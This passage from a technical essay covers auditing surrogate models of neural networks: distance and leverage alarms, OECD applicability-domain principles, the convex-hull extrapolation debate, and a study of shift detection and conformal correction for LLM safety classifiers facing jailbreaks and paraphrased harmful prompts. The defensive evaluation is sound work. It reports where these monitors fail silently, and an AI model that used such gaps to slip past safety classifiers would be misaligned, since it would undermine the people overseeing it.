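Every 100 steps, the program checks for states outside the surrogate's range, gets the library's outputs for them and refits the surrogate, adding new centres where necessary. These updates made a 1,000-step simulation take 5% longer. In a test that started from a rough approximation of the flow, the surrogate ended with 602 centres and still ran about 75% faster than the library. When a surrogate trained on the same approximation was never updated, the simulation became unstable and crashed.

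This procedure uses the alarm well, because each flagged input leads to a query that extends the surrogate's range. But the surrogate becomes hard to read, since no auditor can study 602 centres. The distance also depends on the encoder. Two inputs that differ only in a way the encoder discards get the same two numbers, so an unfamiliar input can appear to be very close to a centre.

Other surrogates need their own measures, especially gated ones, because a reactivating gate can be almost exactly 1 on the side of the data where it should be off. For sparse autoencoders, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a similar measure called support mismatch, which counts inputs that activate features absent from the calibration text.

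### Leverage and the applicability domain

Linear surrogates have a distance measure of their own, called leverage. Let X be the table of fitting inputs, with a column of 1s for the constant. The leverage of a new input x is

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

With a single feature, this becomes

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n fitting inputs. Leverage takes account of correlations, so an input with ordinary values in an unusual combination can have high leverage. A common warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of features plus one. The calculation takes one small matrix inversion and no queries.

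The next table shows both kinds of alarm for the small two-class network, with surrogates fitted at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The threshold happens to be 1.2 for both distance (with k = 2) and leverage. The gaps are differences in the probability of class B, in percentage points.

| x | Distance to nearest centre | Gap of the bump surrogate | Leverage | Gap of the linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
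| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 27 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 44 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 49 | 6.6 | 1 |

At x = 5, the bump surrogate is off by 27 points, but the distance is still below the threshold. For the linear surrogate, leverage rises sixfold between x = 5 and x = 10, while the gap between its predictions and the network's shrinks because both approach certainty.

Chemists have used leverage for years to decide when to trust a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity from its structure. In 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. The third requires "a defined domain of applicability", which means that a model's developer must state the kinds of chemical for which the model can make reliable predictions.

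In its guidance on the principles, the OECD (2007) gives the example of a model fitted to the alcohols from ethanol to heptanol, leaving out pentanol. The model covers pentanol, whose molecular weight is within the fitted range, but not methanol, which is lighter than any of the fitted alcohols, or octanol, which is heavier. A second example is a one-feature model of toxicity to fish, fitted to 86 chemicals, with a warning leverage of 3 · 2/86 ≈ 0.07. Two of eight test chemicals had leverages above this value, as did six of the 86 chemicals used for fitting.

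The guidance compares several ways to draw the boundary. Separate ranges for each feature are the simplest, but they ignore correlations and can enclose large empty spaces. Measures of distance from the centre of the data, including leverage, can also enclose empty spaces. If the fitting data form two clusters, a point halfway between them can have the lowest leverage despite having no data nearby. Estimates of the data's density can detect such gaps, but they also exclude more chemicals. Narrowing any boundary leaves fewer unreliable predictions but more chemicals without a prediction.

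The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) extends the check from the model to each prediction, because even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions. Regulators ask whether the chemical is within the model's domain and, separately, whether the prediction is reliable. They should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the domain. No comparable check is standard for surrogates of neural networks, although a supplier could easily state a surrogate's domain and report whether each explained input falls inside it.

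### Unfamiliar inputs and lost fidelity

The OECD has good reason to keep its two questions separate. A distance-based alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, but an auditor wants to detect lost fidelity, which can also occur on familiar inputs and may not occur on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose an auditor fits a line to the small network's lead at x = 3, 4 and 5. The network is exactly linear there, so the fitted line is 0.5x. At x = 100 the leverage is about 4,600, far above the warning level of 2, but the line still matches the network perfectly because the network has no further bends.

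For the reverse case, suppose that the network has three more units, which together add

20 · [max(0, x − 1.2) − 2 · max(0, x − 1.5) + max(0, x − 1.8)]

to class B's lead. This is a narrow spike that starts at x = 1.2, peaks at 1.5 and ends at 1.8. None of the five fitting points lies within it, so the bump surrogate is unchanged. At x = 1.5 it gives class B a probability of 0.34, while the network now gives 0.995. The input is only 0.5 from the nearest centre and its leverage is 0.225, close to the lowest possible value of 0.2, so neither alarm would trigger. A direct comparison would find the problem quickly. The spike covers 15% of the range from 0 to 4, and 30 random queries in that range would have a 99% chance of hitting it.

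Real surrogates can also fail near the input they are meant to explain, which is where they were least accurate in Burger's two-moons experiment. The same problem occurs in chemistry, where the error is relative to measured toxicity. According to the OECD, neither a halogen atom on a simple carbon chain nor an ester group changes how a chemical harms aquatic life, but a halogen in one particular position next to the ester group makes it drastically more toxic. A check for unfamiliar fragments could pass such a chemical, because each fragment is common.

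A distance alarm is therefore useful for a given surrogate only to the extent that distance predicts the gap between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. An auditor with access to the network can measure this by querying it on a few hundred inputs at various distances from the fitting data, then set the alarm's threshold at the distance where the gap becomes unacceptable.

### The convex-hull objection

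Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, with many features, nearly every new input is outside the data's range. They call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the dataset's convex hull and extrapolation if it does not. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

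They rely on a theorem from 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also finds that the necessary sample grows at least exponentially with d, for three families of distributions.

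Real data can fall outside the hull even more often. Balestriero and colleagues used internal features of an image network to measure how many ImageNet test images fell in the hull of about a million training images. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% did. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30, although the formula for a uniform ball gives a threshold of only about 1,100 points at d = 30. They conclude that current networks practically always extrapolate and, since these networks perform well, that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

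If this is right, an alarm that flags inputs outside the convex hull of the fitting data would flag nearly every input to a surrogate with 100 features. A computer can check whether a new input lies in the hull by solving a linear program, but the check is also of little use for small datasets. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point almost never lies in the hull when there are more features than data points.

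In the most direct reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues that the number of features overstates the number of ways the data vary. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 values in their last hidden layer with an autoencoder. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In this smaller space, nearly all test images lay in the hull of the training images.

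Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They applied eight common dimensionality-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional maps lost this property. Compressing a space can therefore make extrapolation look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's test is less vulnerable to this problem than those maps are. The classifier still works on the compressed values, so they retain most of what it uses on those images, but they may not retain what it would use on other kinds of images.

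Bonnasse-Gahot's reply is more useful to an auditor as evidence that hull membership may be the wrong measure. With the images compressed to 16 dimensions, about half the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted classification errors much better than hull membership did. Images just outside the hull were usually classified correctly, while images inside it but far from any training image were misclassified more often. This pattern held for most combinations of network, dataset and distance measure, though the weakest classifiers on CIFAR-10 were a partial exception.

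Two other papers support a graded measure. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull but much closer to it than the same images with all their pixels shuffled. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy, and replaces the yes-or-no test with a penalty that increases gradually with distance in the network's feature space.

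The objection therefore rules out using the hull to detect out-of-range inputs for surrogates with many features, but it doesn't rule out using distance. However, the evidence for distance concerns errors against true labels, and none of these papers measured whether distance also predicts how much a surrogate's outputs differ from its network's.

### Monitoring a stream of inputs

Single inputs may each look ordinary while the overall mix changes. A shift detector looks for such changes by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample. For a benchmark, Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that label prompts to language models as harmful or harmless. The detector watches only the classifier's scores and needs no correct labels. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

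D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores that are at most s. If 30 of the last 100 scores are higher than any score in the reference sample, D is at least 0.3. The alarm threshold comes from 50 streams without a shift.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections and excludes the rest because an alarm came before the shift or in a matching stream that had no shift. The delay averaged 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 prompts and 45.6 with a window of 200. It varied with the classifier and the shift, from 23.5 prompts for a small DeBERTa classifier on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard 3, a much larger model, on prompts rewritten in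 Singlish.

Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the streams without a shift triggered a false alarm, depending on the classifier. Real traffic may trigger false alarms more often. When Leong gave the DeBERTa classifier a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

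Slow changes are harder to detect. In a simulation that mixed shifted prompts with ordinary ones, the detector caught the change four times out of five only when at least 20% of the new prompts were shifted. A detector that accumulates small deviations over time (CUSUM) reached the same detection rate when 4% were shifted, but it needed about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear because two runs of that experiment gave conflicting results.

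Leong stresses that the benchmark tests whether a detector can detect a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so the scores would have changed even if the classifiers had worked perfectly. For a surrogate, the same detector would be more informative if it monitored the gap between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. Monitoring the surrogate's outputs alone could miss a failure, because a surrogate that returns its usual values on unfamiliar inputs leaves D unchanged.

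### Correcting for a detected shift

Leong also tested whether an automatic correction could restore reliability after an alarm. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and uses a calibration sample to choose the sets so that they contain the true label 90% of the time. This guarantee, called coverage, fails when the inputs change. The correction gives each calibration example x the weight

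w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. To estimate the weights, a logistic regression learns to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal representation. The program then limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

The table shows coverage for paraphrased harmful prompts. Text-Moderation is another small DeBERTa-type classifier, and ShieldGemma is a large classifier like Llama Guard 3.

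| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Text-Moderation | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For three of the four classifiers, the correction did almost nothing and gave no error message. Their representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, enough for the regression to separate old from new inputs perfectly. Every calibration example then received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to using no weights.

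A simple number reveals this failure. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

equals the number of calibration examples, here 300, when all the weights are the same. A value close to 300 straight after an alarm therefore means that the correction is not working. Compressing the representation to 32 dimensions before the regression helped. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights became equal again for both. Leong did not measure coverage with compression on the other shifts.

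The coverage figures come from a test in which all the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, which breaks the method's assumption that only the inputs change. Leong also did not measure the size of the label sets, and a set that contains both labels always includes the correct one without showing which it is.

An auditor of a surrogate can often avoid these weights. Operators of a safety classifier rarely have true labels for new prompts, so they must reuse old examples. A surrogate is judged against the network's output, which an auditor with access to the network can get with one query per input. After an alarm, the auditor can query the network on a few hundred of the new inputs and directly measure the gaps between its outputs and the surrogate's.
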